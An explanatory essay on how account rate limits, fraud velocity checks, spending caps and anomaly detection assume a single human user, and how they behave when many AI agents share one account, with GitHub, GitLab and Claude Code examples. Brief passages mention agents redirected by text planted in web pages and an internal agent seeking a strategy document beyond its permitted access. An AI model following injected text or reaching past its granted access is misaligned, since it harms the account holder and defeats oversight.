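# Limits built for human speed when many AI agents share one account

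## What do account limits assume about the person behind the account?

Most online accounts limit how much anyone can do through them in a given time. A website accepts a certain number of requests a minute from each user, a card issuer checks a sudden run of payments, and an employer's security team gets an alert when someone opens far more files than usual. Companies mostly set these limits by watching people use their services by hand. AI agents now use the same accounts, often several at once. PHP Boy Scout's *I blamed the agents for my rate limit* (2026) describes a developer with more than twenty agent sessions that proposed code changes, read test results and commented on issues. Until late October, they all used his personal access token for GitLab, a site where programmers store and review code, so GitLab counted their requests as his.

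The developer here is the *principal*, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and whose account it uses. His token is a *credential*, something that proves to a service that a request comes from the account. Passwords, card numbers and the session cookies that browsers keep after login can also be credentials. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions such as browsing, buying, posting or running code, rather than only answering questions. Each running copy is an *agent instance*.

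*Delegation* is a principal's grant of authority to an agent, with or without stated limits. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that a delegate only exercises an entitlement the principal already holds, and Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, also keep the user as the contracting party. That principle does not settle how many delegates may use one entitlement at the same time. The service often cannot detect the delegation. According to South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a body that maintains login standards), logs often do not distinguish an agent's request on a user's behalf from the user's own.

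### Four kinds of pace control

A *pace control* is any control that limits or flags activity based on how much happens in a given time. Each one needs a *limit key*, the unit for which the service counts activity, such as a user, token, session, network address or whole organisation.

The simplest account limit is the *rate limit*, which caps the number of requests a service accepts in a given period. Once the limit is reached, the server rejects further requests with error code 429, "Too Many Requests", and usually includes the wait time in its response. In October, GitLab (2026) introduced limits for free accounts that count signed-in requests per user and per top-level group (a team's or company's shared area), and that allow 60 anonymous requests an hour per network address.

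When many agents share an account, it matters a lot whether a service counts requests by user, credential or organisation. Sentry, an error-monitoring service, counts by the caller's identity, regardless of token, according to its *Rate Limits* page, so a user who creates ten tokens for ten agents gets no more requests than before. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, requires operators to count requests at least by each combination of credential and network address. Ten credentials could therefore bring ten allowances, unless the operator adds one of the wider quotas that the specification recommends. Anthropic and OpenAI count requests to their models by organisation, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), so everyone in a company shares one allowance. Buildkite, which runs automated software builds, applies both an organisation-wide limit and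 a per-user limit, so that one runaway script cannot use up everybody's quota. It has a separate per-user limit for machine users.

A *velocity check* is a fraud rule that counts events, such as payments or logins, in a recent time window for a given card number, account, device or delivery address. Fraud teams write these rules to catch thieves who work fast, for example by testing a list of stolen card numbers or emptying an account before its owner notices. Crossing the threshold therefore has heavier consequences than a 429 error. The bank or shop may decline the payment, hold it for review, or ask the customer for further proof of identity.

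*Spending caps* limit how much money can be spent per transaction, per period or in total. *RATION* (2026), a proposed access-control system for agents, distinguishes a per-action limit, which sets the largest value allowed in a single tool call, from a total limit on the number of calls or their combined value. The difference may not matter much with one agent, but twenty agents can each respect a $100 limit per purchase and together spend $2,000 in a single round, which only a total limit would prevent. GitLab has a total limit for on-demand use of its AI features by free-tier customers. When that use reaches $25,000 in a calendar month, GitLab switches it off until the cap resets.

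*Anomaly detection* works without a published limit. The service compares current activity with a *baseline*, a learned record of what is normal for the account or for people in similar jobs. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), which sets out Google's plans for workplace security, gives the example of an employee who opens six times as many files as their peers (500% more). The system can then allow the access, deny it, or issue a challenge, which asks the employee for a written reason, a touch of a physical security key, or a manager's approval.

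### What the controls take for granted

All four kinds of limit assume, to varying degrees, that each account is used by one actor, that this actor does one thing at a time, and that the actor is a human being who tires, sleeps and hesitates before doing something expensive.

For much of the internet's history, the account holder was usually also the person operating the account, a premise Zhang and Xu describe as relatively stable. There were always exceptions, such as assistants who booked flights for their bosses and couples who shared a password, but a couple adds only one more person to the account. Few services explicitly limited users to doing one thing at a time. Sentry comes close, because it caps how many requests a caller can have in progress at once as well as how many arrive per second. Most other services relied on the fact that one person can't do many things at once.

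Account limits have depended on human fatigue and hesitation more than people usually recognize. Zuplo's *How to Rate Limit AI Agents Beyond Request Counts* contrasts a person, who calls a service a handful of times a minute and then takes a break, with an agent that makes fifty calls in ten seconds and then makes none for an hour. Zuplo has an interest in the problem because it sells rate-limiting software, but the contrast is hard to dispute. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards whatever gets the most clicks. Within seconds, the agent makes hundreds of separate calls that pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. An analyst doing the same by hand would need hours, which would allow time to notice a mistake.

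Designers themselves provide the best evidence that they assumed a human user. Valente and Zalewski write that BeyondCorp, the access model Google published in 2014, was built on the assumptions, among others, that whoever requests access is human and acts at human speed. They now consider both of these assumptions out of date.

Some limits, however, already allow for software. GitLab based its new limits on how customers use the site, which includes running scripts and agents. GitLab Dedicated, a version that GitLab runs separately for each large customer, has separate limits for the API, the interface meant for software, and for the web pages meant for people. GitLab's *Authenticated user rate limits* lists a limit for each user of between 1,200 and 60,000 requests a minute through the API, depending on the size of the installation, and between 120 and 6,000 through the web pages. So GitLab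 expected software to use the API and mostly people to use the web pages. An agent that controls a browser is held to the web limits, which rely most on the assumption that the user is a person.

### The limit that nobody wrote down

Even the smallest of those API allowances comes to twenty requests a second, or about 1.7 million a day. No one working by hand gets anywhere near that, because for each request a person has to read the page, decide what to do and type it in. That effort also limited how much people did where there was no written limit, as at many complaints desks and public consultations.

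Scripts removed the restraint of human effort from repetitive work decades ago. Services learned to cope, partly by treating inhuman request rates as a sign of a bot, one of several signals that Pattison and colleagues list. But a conventional bot performs a single simple function, so people were still restrained by the effort of tasks that need judgement, such as writing a complaint that fits the facts, comparing forty contracts or answering a company's reply. Agents can now do a good deal of this work because they can weigh options, adapt to a reply and try something else. Pattison and colleagues welcome the change, since in their view many online harms persist because individuals lack the time, information or coordination to respond to them, but a company that has relied on most customers giving up may not.

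A control calibrated on people can fail in two opposite ways when agents arrive. It can block agents that have every right to be there. In *Rate limited with CLI and Claude Code Terminal*, a customer of the hosting company Railway reports hitting a rate limit with around five sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working on the customer's own services. The reply was that Railway could not raise the limit for a user or a workspace, along with a suggestion to deploy by another route. A single agent can be enough. The author of Zuplo's *Never Ship an MCP Server Without a Rate Limit* (2026) ran into the 5,000-requests-an-hour ceiling of GitHub, another code-hosting site, about two minutes into one mostly read-only conversation. (If the agent used up that allowance alone, it was sending some forty requests a second, so other software on the account may well have spent part of it earlier.)

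A limit can also fail without anyone noticing, when an agent stays under it but still uses far more than a person would. Zuplo gives the example of an agent that processes records steadily at just under a per-minute limit for twenty-four hours and consumes more than a person would in a week. Raising the limit to allow legitimate bursts lets this agent use even more, while lowering it blocks more legitimate work. Zuplo concludes that no single limit can handle both bursts and steady use, which seems right for a plain count per minute. It recommends adding a longer-term quota, which helps with the steady agent.

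### More activity and more influence

Whether an account holder gains anything important from running many agents on one account depends on whether the extra activity gets past the limits and whether it gives the holder more influence over what other people and institutions do.

An account can carry a lot of activity without having much effect on other people. An agent that reads thousands of bug reports in an afternoon has changed almost nothing for anyone else, and twenty shopping agents with one credit card still share one credit line. Much of what a person can bring about depends on *standing*, which is what others grant them because of who they are, such as credit, reputation, job authority, or the legal capacity to sign a contract. A junior employee who runs twenty agents still lacks a director's authority to sign contracts. The main argument against worrying about account limits is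 that money and standing were always the real constraints, so speed adds little. That argument is weaker where results depend on volume or persistence, because there the main limit on trying again was the person's own time.

### Three situations that look alike

When an account that normally produces four actions a minute suddenly produces forty, the service can be sure only that the login is valid and that activity has jumped. The holder's agents may be working as asked, making a mistake, or following someone else's instructions, such as text an attacker planted in a web page. Or an intruder may have stolen the credentials and may be running agents too.

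The right response depends on what is causing the activity. A tight limit is clearly good against an intruder, and *OpenPort Protocol* gives one reason, which is that a thief with a stolen key should not be able to list or copy out data quickly. When an agent has gone wrong, its principal also wants it stopped, preferably with an explanation and without losing access to the account. When the agents are doing what the principal asked, the harm comes from blocking them.

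Valente and Zalewski discuss versions of these cases. An outsider buys a contractor's login and reveals the intrusion by asking for data unrelated to the contractor's work. An internal agent with permission to read sales reports seeks a sensitive strategy document, and it passes the older checks because both the agent and the person who prompted it have valid identities. An administrator who has just looked up basic facts about the company's systems starts a series of high-risk operations in such quick succession that an agent is probably helping, and the system requires a touch of the security key. The touch is good evidence against a remote thief, but it doesn't show whether the agent is doing what the administrator wanted, because an administrator can touch the key without knowing that the agent is doing something else.

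Speed itself is also unlikely to remain a useful sign of fraud. Zhang and Xu list weaker fraud-detection signals among the legitimate reasons a platform may have to restrict automated use of accounts. A burst of payments is a strong warning if only thieves act at machine speed, but it becomes a weaker one as more honest customers let agents shop for them.

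## How much more can one person do with many agents?

Reported cases range from about five agents per person to several dozen. The Railway customer who hit a rate limit had around five coding sessions open, and the developer on GitLab had more than twenty. Companies that make coding tools now sell parallel work as an ordinary feature. KBI.Media's *GitHub Evolves Platform Into Agent HQ As Developer Growth Hits Record Highs* describes a "mission control" in GitHub's Agent HQ, where a developer picks agents from a fleet and assigns them parallel work. GitHub also offers a list of tasks in progress for people running several sessions of Copilot, its coding assistant. Neither description gives a typical number or a maximum. GitHub has designed its new storage system so that thousands of agents can send changes to one project at once, but those agents may work for many different people.

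The largest well-documented case comes from mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026. The theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, already had a human proof. The agents wrote out every step in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs mechanically. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the coordination software, reports that this took 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Lean's main proof library. That is roughly 2,700 theorems a day. The coordination software tracked which theorems depended on which, so agents could work on separate parts at the same time and reuse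 each other's results. Anthropic reports that the agents produced about six billion output tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates.

Few account holders work under such favourable conditions. The agents ran on Anthropic's own internal model, so no outside company's account limits restricted their access to the computing power they needed. Lean could also check their proofs without anyone reading them, but most of what people want from agents can't be checked this way.

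### GitHub's totals for September 2026

GitHub publishes the best figures on what agents do across a whole platform. Programmers there save their changes as *commits*, upload them in a *push*, and open a *pull request* to propose that a project adopt them. Someone with permission then *merges* the pull request or rejects it.

According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report (2026) shows that 110 million pull requests in September started with an agent's first draft, about six times as many as in March. These pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% of the total. GitHub treats these numbers as minimums because it counts only the agents it can detect. The same figures imply that pull requests without a detected agent also grew, from about 90 million in March to perhaps 150 million or more in September,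 though some of those probably came from agents too.

Commits grew even faster. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion in September, more than five times the number a year earlier, according to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. Merges rose to nearly four times their earlier level, so the number of changes projects adopted grew somewhat less than the number people saved. GitHub has presumably changed what it counts, so comparisons with older commit counts are risky. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* describes a projected 14 billion commits for 2026 as a fourteenfold increase, which implies about one billion in 2025, but the new report gives 12.9 billion for the year to September 2025.

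None of these totals shows how activity is spread over accounts. GitHub has more than 225 million developers, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, so 110 million pull requests is less than one for every two developers. Agents could have opened one pull request each for 110 million people, or a hundred each for about a million people. Only the second case would suggest that some accounts have become far more active than a person could be.

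*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers a partial view of the distribution, based on the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a minority of very prolific contributors produced it. For the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Agents don't explain all of that, because the same group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, when the paper's methods detected no AI use. Still, other people seem to check the most active contributors' work least.

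### From more activity to more finished work

Some of the extra activity may have little purpose. DonanımHaber describes a trend called "tokenmaxxing", in which engineers compete on company leaderboards to use the most AI. Counts of commits or tokens are therefore a poor measure of what anybody gained. Studies that track what happens to the work afterward give more useful evidence.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without limits on use. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

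AI use accounts for only part of that doubling. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two alternative methods gave average gains from adoption of only about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically firm. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

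The spending figures give a better idea of how much output extra AI work adds. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. Part of the rise in spending probably reflects a switch from another tool, Cursor, which the company dropped in February 2026. The study did not count how many agents each developer ran.

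The additional output seems to be real work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their changes into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

That last result is less reassuring than it appears, because the company also changed how it checked the work. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reversals reflect only the mistakes that somebody notices, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out hidden costs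 to quality. They also regard the company as close to a best case for AI adoption, so other firms should probably expect smaller gains.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised releases, the finished versions that developers publish, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages applied to the same developers, each release would now take more than twice as much coding activity as before. Of the three measures, only downloads depend on other people wanting the result, and agents can't create that demand by writing more code.

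### A simple model of effect

A rough formula helps to separate the places where extra activity can get lost:

effect = actions attempted × share the service accepts × share that others act on

An account's limits mostly determine the second term. The third depends on the people or systems that receive the action, such as a reviewer who merges a change or a shop that ships an order. More agents directly raise only the first term, and they can lower the other two.

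Suppose the volunteers who run an open-source project can review 100 pull requests a month and receive 100, ten of them from one developer. They merge 80% of what they review, so eight of the developer's changes go in. The developer then has agents write 500 pull requests a month, but GitHub's caps on open pull requests let only 200 through. With the 90 from other people, the volunteers now have 290 in the queue and can still review only 100. If they choose at random and the agents' work is as good as the developer's own, they review about 69 from this developer and merge about 55.

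In the second case, a city lets residents book its tennis courts online for free, and the website confirms every booking automatically, with no human review. A resident who used to book two hours a week has agents book 100 hours. Each booking immediately keeps someone else off the court, so 50 times as many attempts have 50 times the effect, at least until the courts are full.

| Case | Attempted | Accepted by the service | Acted on by others | Effect |
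|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes by hand | 10 | 100% | 80% | 8 merged |
| Code changes with agents | 500 | 40% | about 28% | about 55 merged |
| Court bookings by hand | 2 | 100% | 100% | 2 hours |
| Court bookings with agents | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100 hours |

In the first case, fifty times as many attempts produced about seven times the effect. That is still a large increase, and it took reviews away from the other contributors, who used to get all 90 of their pull requests reviewed and now get about 31. A fixed amount of human attention limits how much the project changes in total, but it doesn't protect anyone's share from an account that submits far more than the rest. The volunteers could protect each person's share by reviewing at most ten pull requests per person, which would put the developer back at eight merged changes no matter how many agents were running. The city could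 do the same with a limit of, say, four hours a week per resident.

GitHub's figures give some support to the assumption that agents' work is as good as a person's. In September, projects merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others, @IT reports. In February, the agents' rate was 83%, slightly below the rate for the others. A weakness of the comparison is that the person who merges a change is sometimes the person whose agent wrote it. About 55% of commits since June went into newly created projects, many of which probably have a single owner who can approve every change alone.

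The model also helps to explain why the Fermat project got so much out of its agents. Lean checked the proofs mechanically, and other agents could build on a theorem once it was in place, so neither step had to wait for a human reader. The software company also came to rely less on human reviewers when it handed reviews to AI. Late in the study period it began to approve some pull requests automatically, which removed, for those changes, the human review that makes the first example so different from the second.

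## What happens to a rate limit when many agents share one user's allowance?

Two services that advertise the same limit of 60 requests a minute can accept very different numbers of requests because they count them in different ways. They may also differ in whose requests they add together, which matters even more when one person runs twenty agents.

### How a server counts requests

Many servers use a method called the *token bucket*. The server keeps a counter for each account, which engineers picture as a bucket of tokens (unrelated to access tokens or to the tokens that language models generate). The bucket holds at most b tokens and starts full. Each request removes one token, and the server adds new ones at a steady rate of r per second until the bucket is full again. If a request arrives when the bucket is empty, the server rejects it. In any t seconds, an account can therefore make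 at most

b + rt

requests, which is the saved stock plus whatever the server adds in the meantime.

Suppose the bucket holds 100 tokens and refills at one per second. Starting with a full bucket, the account can make 100 requests at once, 160 within a minute, 3,700 within an hour and 86,500 within a day, by which point the initial 100 tokens hardly matter. Someone who opens a few pages and then reads for ten minutes mostly uses tokens already in the bucket, while agents that work through the night use the refill. An operator can therefore keep a generous refill rate for years without any human customer coming close to using all of it.

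A *fixed window* is simpler. The server counts requests from, say, 10:00 to 11:00, then starts again from zero. But an account can use one full allowance at 10:59 and another at 11:00, which is twice the hourly limit in about two minutes. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* describes this kind of count for software that connects to the site, since each response states when the current window resets.

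A *sliding window* removes the weakness by always counting the most recent hour or minute. An exact count requires the server to store the time of each request, so many servers estimate instead. They add a share of the previous window's count to the current window's count. Fifteen seconds into a minute, for example, three quarters of the last sixty seconds belong to the minute before. If the account made 80 requests in that minute and has made 30 since, the estimate is 30 + 0.75 × 80 = 90.

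Services often combine a *burst limit* over a short period with a *sustained limit* over a longer one. GitLab counts the burst limit per minute and the sustained limit per hour, according to PHP Boy Scout. The burst limit protects the servers from a sudden rush of requests. Zuplo recommends longer-term quotas, such as the sustained limit, for steady agents.

A program that gets a 429 error should wait as long as the server specifies and then try again. This works well for one program. But if twenty agents on one account are all told they can resume at 11:00 and do so in the same second, they may immediately hit the burst limit again. The usual remedy is for each agent to add a random delay. GitHub also advises programs to wait exponentially longer after each failure, and warns that it may ban software that keeps sending requests while over the limit.

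### Twenty agents under GitHub's limits

GitHub allows a signed-in user 5,000 requests an hour in total across all the user's personal access tokens and the apps acting on the user's behalf. As at Sentry, creating more tokens therefore doesn't raise the limit.

GitHub also has "secondary limits", some of which are counted in points. A read usually uses one point and a change usually uses five. An account can use 900 points a minute at any one *endpoint* (an address that handles one kind of operation), which allows 900 reads or 180 changes. Other secondary limits apply to simultaneous requests and to new content, such as comments and bug reports. The table divides each limit equally among twenty agents, assuming GitHub counts the secondary limits per user too.

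| GitHub's limit | Whole account | Each of twenty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 5,000 | 250 |
| Points per minute at one endpoint | 900 | 45 |
| Requests in progress at once | 100 | 5 |
| New posts per minute | 80 | 4 |
| New posts per hour | 500 | 25 |

Suppose 20 agents each try to post 30 comments an hour on bug reports. That makes 600 comments, but GitHub accepts only 500, so the agents average 25 each. Seventeen agents would be enough to reach the limit, and the last three add nothing to the total. The published limits don't reserve a share for each agent, so one fast agent could take most of the allowance. The agents also can't find out how close they are to the limit, because GitHub offers no way to check the status of secondary limits like this one.

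The agents lose only a sixth of what they wanted to post, and the account can still post 12,000 times a day. How does that compare with a person? GitHub's 1.3 billion merged pull requests in a year, a figure @IT reports, come to about six per registered developer, but many of those accounts are probably idle. A fairer comparison is someone who works on GitHub all day and posts perhaps 40 times, counting every comment. The agents' account could post 300 times as much. (GitHub describes 500 an hour as a general figure and sets lower limits for some kinds of content, so 12,000 is a maximum.)

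Much of that gap exists because the limit is hourly. GitHub publishes no daily limit on posts, and a person who posted 500 times in one hour would be unlikely to do it again in each of the next 23. Even a cap of 500 a day would let the account post more than twelve times as much as the busy person.

The total would be much higher if GitHub counted by token or session. N agents that share a limit of L requests can make L requests in total, or L/N each on average. If each agent had its own limit of L, they could make N × L. Twenty agents allowed 500 posts an hour each could make 10,000 an hour, or 240,000 a day, and every further agent would add another 12,000 a day.

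Some of GitHub's allowances do grow with things other than the number of tokens. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, normally gets 1,000 requests an hour for each *repository* (the storage area for one project), so jobs spread over twenty repositories could make 20,000. An app that an organization installs gets its own allowance, which starts at 5,000 an hour and rises by 50 for each user or repository beyond the first twenty, up to 12,500. These rules suit large organizations, which need more requests than small ones, but they also mean that one person can trigger more than the 5,000 requests an hour allowed per user.

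A single request can also be counted several times, by different identifiers. GitLab's staff handbook page *Rate Limiting* describes an outer layer run by the network company Cloudflare, which can count requests by network address, session cookie or token. Counting by cookie or token keeps colleagues who share an office connection from using up each other's allowance. But Cloudflare can't tell which GitLab user or group a request belongs to, so it can count one user's twenty agents as twenty visitors if they have separate tokens. GitLab's own software, behind that layer, can recognize them as one user.

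### GitLab's new limits

GitLab has limited requests per user for years. In December 2020, it announced that from January 2021 each user could make up to 2,000 requests a minute through the API and 1,000 a minute by other routes, such as web pages (GitLab, 2020). It expected the limits to affect only automated traffic, not people using a browser.

On September 17, 2026, GitLab (2026) announced that it would replace its limits with ones that depend on the customer's subscription. It expected load on its site to grow several times over during the year. The new limits took effect for free accounts and anonymous requests on October 19, after two four-hour trials earlier that month, and will apply to the paid plans, Premium and Ultimate, in January 2027. GitLab also plans to sell extra capacity to customers who regularly need more than their plan allows.

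GitLab limits requests both per user and per top-level group, and each limit covers a weakness in the other. With only a user limit, a company could get more requests by creating more users. With only a group limit, one employee's agents could use up the whole company's allowance. Even with both limits, one employee's agents can slow down colleagues when the group is close to its limit, but they can't use more than that employee's own allowance.

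GitLab considered its customers' usage and the limits on similar platforms when it set the numbers. It reports that almost all users were already within the new limits, but that could be true even if every user with many agents was over them.

### The developer who tripped his own limit

Ten days after the change, PHP Boy Scout published the case of the developer with more than twenty agent sessions on one free GitLab account. He kept getting 429 errors and blamed the agents, so he began giving each agent role a service account, an identity separate from his own. The next morning, the errors returned within minutes of him sitting down to work, although the agents had been idle all night.

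He asked the agent session that coordinates the others to find the cause. GitLab's responses include a running count of requests in the current window, which the session checked every ten seconds. The session also watched the network connections of the server where the agents ran. Another session logged which programs on his Mac were contacting GitLab, once a second for five minutes.

The trace ruled out almost every possible source of the requests. The agents' server made no requests except the checks themselves, which used about 6% of the allowance. The programs that ran automated builds contacted GitLab constantly, but they had their own tokens and didn't affect his count. His browser made no requests when left alone with a few tabs open. At about a quarter to ten, the count jumped from 9 to 78 within ten seconds. About eight minutes later, it jumped again, from 94 to 130, and triggered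 the error.

His agents had sent him several merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests), and he was clicking the links one after another to review them. A merge request page loads, then makes separate requests for the code changes, discussion, test results and approvals. The session estimated that each page made 25 to 35 requests. The error message gave a burst limit of 100, so opening four pages in quick succession was enough to reach it.

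GitLab had promised that browsing would not change. Its documentation, which still called the free limits "proposed", listed a separate allowance of 200 web requests a minute. The developer couldn't explain why his error message gave a limit of 100. Both limits are far below the 1,000 a minute that GitLab announced in 2020, when it expected that people using browsers would never notice the limit.

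The agents contributed only indirectly, by producing so many small changes for him to review that he opened several at once. They had used none of the allowance that morning, so they did not crowd him out.

Still, the numbers show how easily agents could crowd someone out. Suppose the limit is 100 requests a minute across everything the user does, and each of twenty agents makes four requests a minute, spread evenly. Together they use 80, and all of them get through. That leaves 20 for the person, who needs 25 to 35 to open a single page. The human is locked out first, even though the agents make four fifths of the requests. A person's use comes in bursts, and a browser can't show half a merge request now and the rest in the next minute. An agent can usually wait, and loses only a little time. (If GitLab does keep a separate allowance for web pages, agents that use the API would not cause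 this problem, but agents that control a browser would.)

GitHub similarly counts what a user writes on the website toward its limits on new posts. If twenty agents have used up the 500 posts for the hour, the user may be unable to comment on their work or tell collaborators to ignore it. Agents that work through an app can also block the user's own scripts. Certain apps approved by large customers get 15,000 requests an hour, but those requests also count against the 5,000 for the user's personal tokens. After an app has made 10,000 requests, it can make 5,000 more, but the personal tokens have none left.

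DonanımHaber reports that Peter Steinberger, founder of the agent project OpenClaw, said his team often hit GitHub's API limits and complained that the system was not designed for agents. The person who is supposed to check the agents may have the most to lose from a shared limit. If the limit blocks that person's browser while the agents continue, review slows down and unreviewed work piles up.

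### Subscriptions priced for people

Most people who run agents also face a limit from the company that supplies the AI model. Many pay a fixed monthly price, which works for the seller as long as customers use roughly the expected amount. When customers typed each question and waited for the answer, the number of questions was a fair guide to the seller's cost.

GitHub used to count Copilot requests this way. The $10 Pro plan included 300 "premium" requests a month, according to LeMagIT's *Copilot : GitHub restreint l’accès aux abonnés individuels*, and GitHub counted a request to an expensive model as several. A quick question and an agent session lasting hours could use the same share of the allowance. By April 2026, GitHub was finding that a handful of requests often cost it more than the customer's monthly payment.

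That month GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its individual paid plans and tightened the session and weekly limits for existing subscribers. Both limits counted the tokens processed, weighted by model. The session limit protected the service at busy times. GitHub had added the weekly limit because of long tasks running in parallel, and it advised customers close to a limit to run fewer tasks at once. Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers at the time, LeMagIT reports, though GitHub did not disclose how many the change affected.

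On June 1, GitHub (2026) replaced Copilot's premium requests with credits that customers use up according to the number of tokens processed. Businesses can pool their employees' credits and set a budget for each user. GitLab (2026) offers similar per-user caps for its own AI credits.

AI Central's *The Agentic Bill Comes Due* describes a developer on the $39 Pro+ plan who used 8% of the month's 7,000 credits in two hours on the first day. At that rate, the allowance would last 25 hours. If the developer was running one session, five like it would use up the allowance in 5 hours, and twenty in 1.25 hours. Another developer reported that a single request on a large project cost more than $6. Both complaints were posted on an online forum, so they probably come from some of the heaviest or unluckiest users.

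A limit that counts tokens makes it much harder to gain from running many agents on one plan. Twenty agents use the allowance about twenty times as fast as one, but they don't increase it. They can get less done in total than one agent would if they repeat each other's work.

Anthropic set up similar limits for Claude Code. It originally had only a five-hour limit, which starts with the customer's first message. Anthropic added a weekly limit on August 28, 2025, according to *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026). The five-hour limit restricts bursts of use, and the weekly limit restricts people who run agents day and night. Vonk schedules heavy work for just after the weekly reset, when an agent that may spend two hours on one project has a full allowance to draw on.

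Anthropic has since loosened both limits. It doubled the five-hour allowance in May 2026 and, a week later, temporarily raised the weekly allowance by 50% (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). On September 14, it permanently raised the weekly allowance by 25%, according to Saini's *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (2026). In late October, it removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200-a-month Ultra plan but left their weekly allowance unchanged (EconoTimes, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*, 2026). These subscribers can now run as many agents at once as their weekly allowance supports, but if they use it up early, they must wait for the weekly reset.

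A subscription allowance limits what a customer gets for the monthly price, but it doesn't stop them from buying more elsewhere. AI Central describes a Copilot customer who planned to use up the monthly credits in the first week and then switch to OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. For customers like this, the allowance mainly affects how much they pay, and the number of agents they can run depends on how much they are willing to spend.

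### Limits built to protect servers

One could object that this asks too much of rate limits, because companies introduced them to protect their servers, not to limit anybody's influence. The companies' explanations mostly support this. GitHub says it wants to prevent abuse and keep its API available to everyone, and GitLab says it wants to stop any single workload from slowing the site for others.

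Agents also put real load on the servers. GitHub added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage this year to cope with AI-generated code, according to Tom's Hardware (*GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*, 2026). Each change that agents submit can set off a series of automated tests, so the servers' work grows faster than the number of requests.

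Limits on AI models also follow the supply of computing power, so they can rise without any change in a customer's standing. Anthropic doubled its five-hour allowance when it gained the use of a large SpaceX data center, as ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits* describes. At the same time, it raised one API limit for new customers from 30,000 input tokens a minute to 500,000.

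The objection is right about the purpose of most rate limits, but it gives no reason to think they will limit one account's influence. A limit that protects servers can restrain influence by accident, and that restraint weakens whenever the company buys more servers. The company has no particular reason to consider what a customer could do to other people with seventeen times the allowance.

GitHub's limits on new posts are a partial exception. They are much tighter than its general limits, even though a short comment probably takes few resources to store, and they also count posts that people write by hand on the website. GitHub doesn't give a separate reason for them, but the obvious one is to prevent spam, so the scarce resource they protect is at least partly other people's attention.

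Even so, 500 posts an hour is far too many for most readers. If one account sent them all to a small project, a volunteer who spent a minute on each would read 60 in the first hour. The other 440 would still be waiting, and the account could then send 500 more.

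## How do payment fraud checks treat a customer's own agents?

Banks use velocity checks to protect customers rather than servers, because a sudden run of payments may mean that somebody else has the card. If the customer's own agents are making the payments, the bank may decline purchases the customer asked for, or block the card.

### How a velocity check is built

Each time a payment arrives, the bank counts the payments in a recent window, adds up their value and measures the time since the previous one. Suppose a customer pays $20 by card at 2:00 pm, $35 at 2:20, $15 at 2:50 and $60 at 2:55. At the last payment, the count for the past hour is four, the total is $130 and the gap is five minutes. The bank can do the same for ten minutes, a day or a month, and can also count the different shops, devices or network addresses. Shops often do the reverse, such as counting how many different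 cards one device has tried.

The simplest way to use these numbers is a fixed rule. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (Sajja, 2026) lists eight typical rules drawn from earlier research. One flags a card with more than three payments in an hour, and another flags more than two failed payments on a card in an hour. Banks rarely publish their real thresholds because thieves would then stay just below them.

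Banks can also feed the numbers into a statistical model. In *Transaction Aggregation as a Strategy for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2009), Whitrow and colleagues found that adding up a card's payments over several days often caught fraud better than judging each payment alone. According to Sajja, Bahnsen and colleagues found in 2016 that payment counts over recent periods and the time since the last payment were among the strongest predictors of card fraud. With a model, four payments in an hour don't have to trigger anything by themselves. They might greatly raise the risk score of a week-old account but barely change the score of a customer who does this every Saturday.

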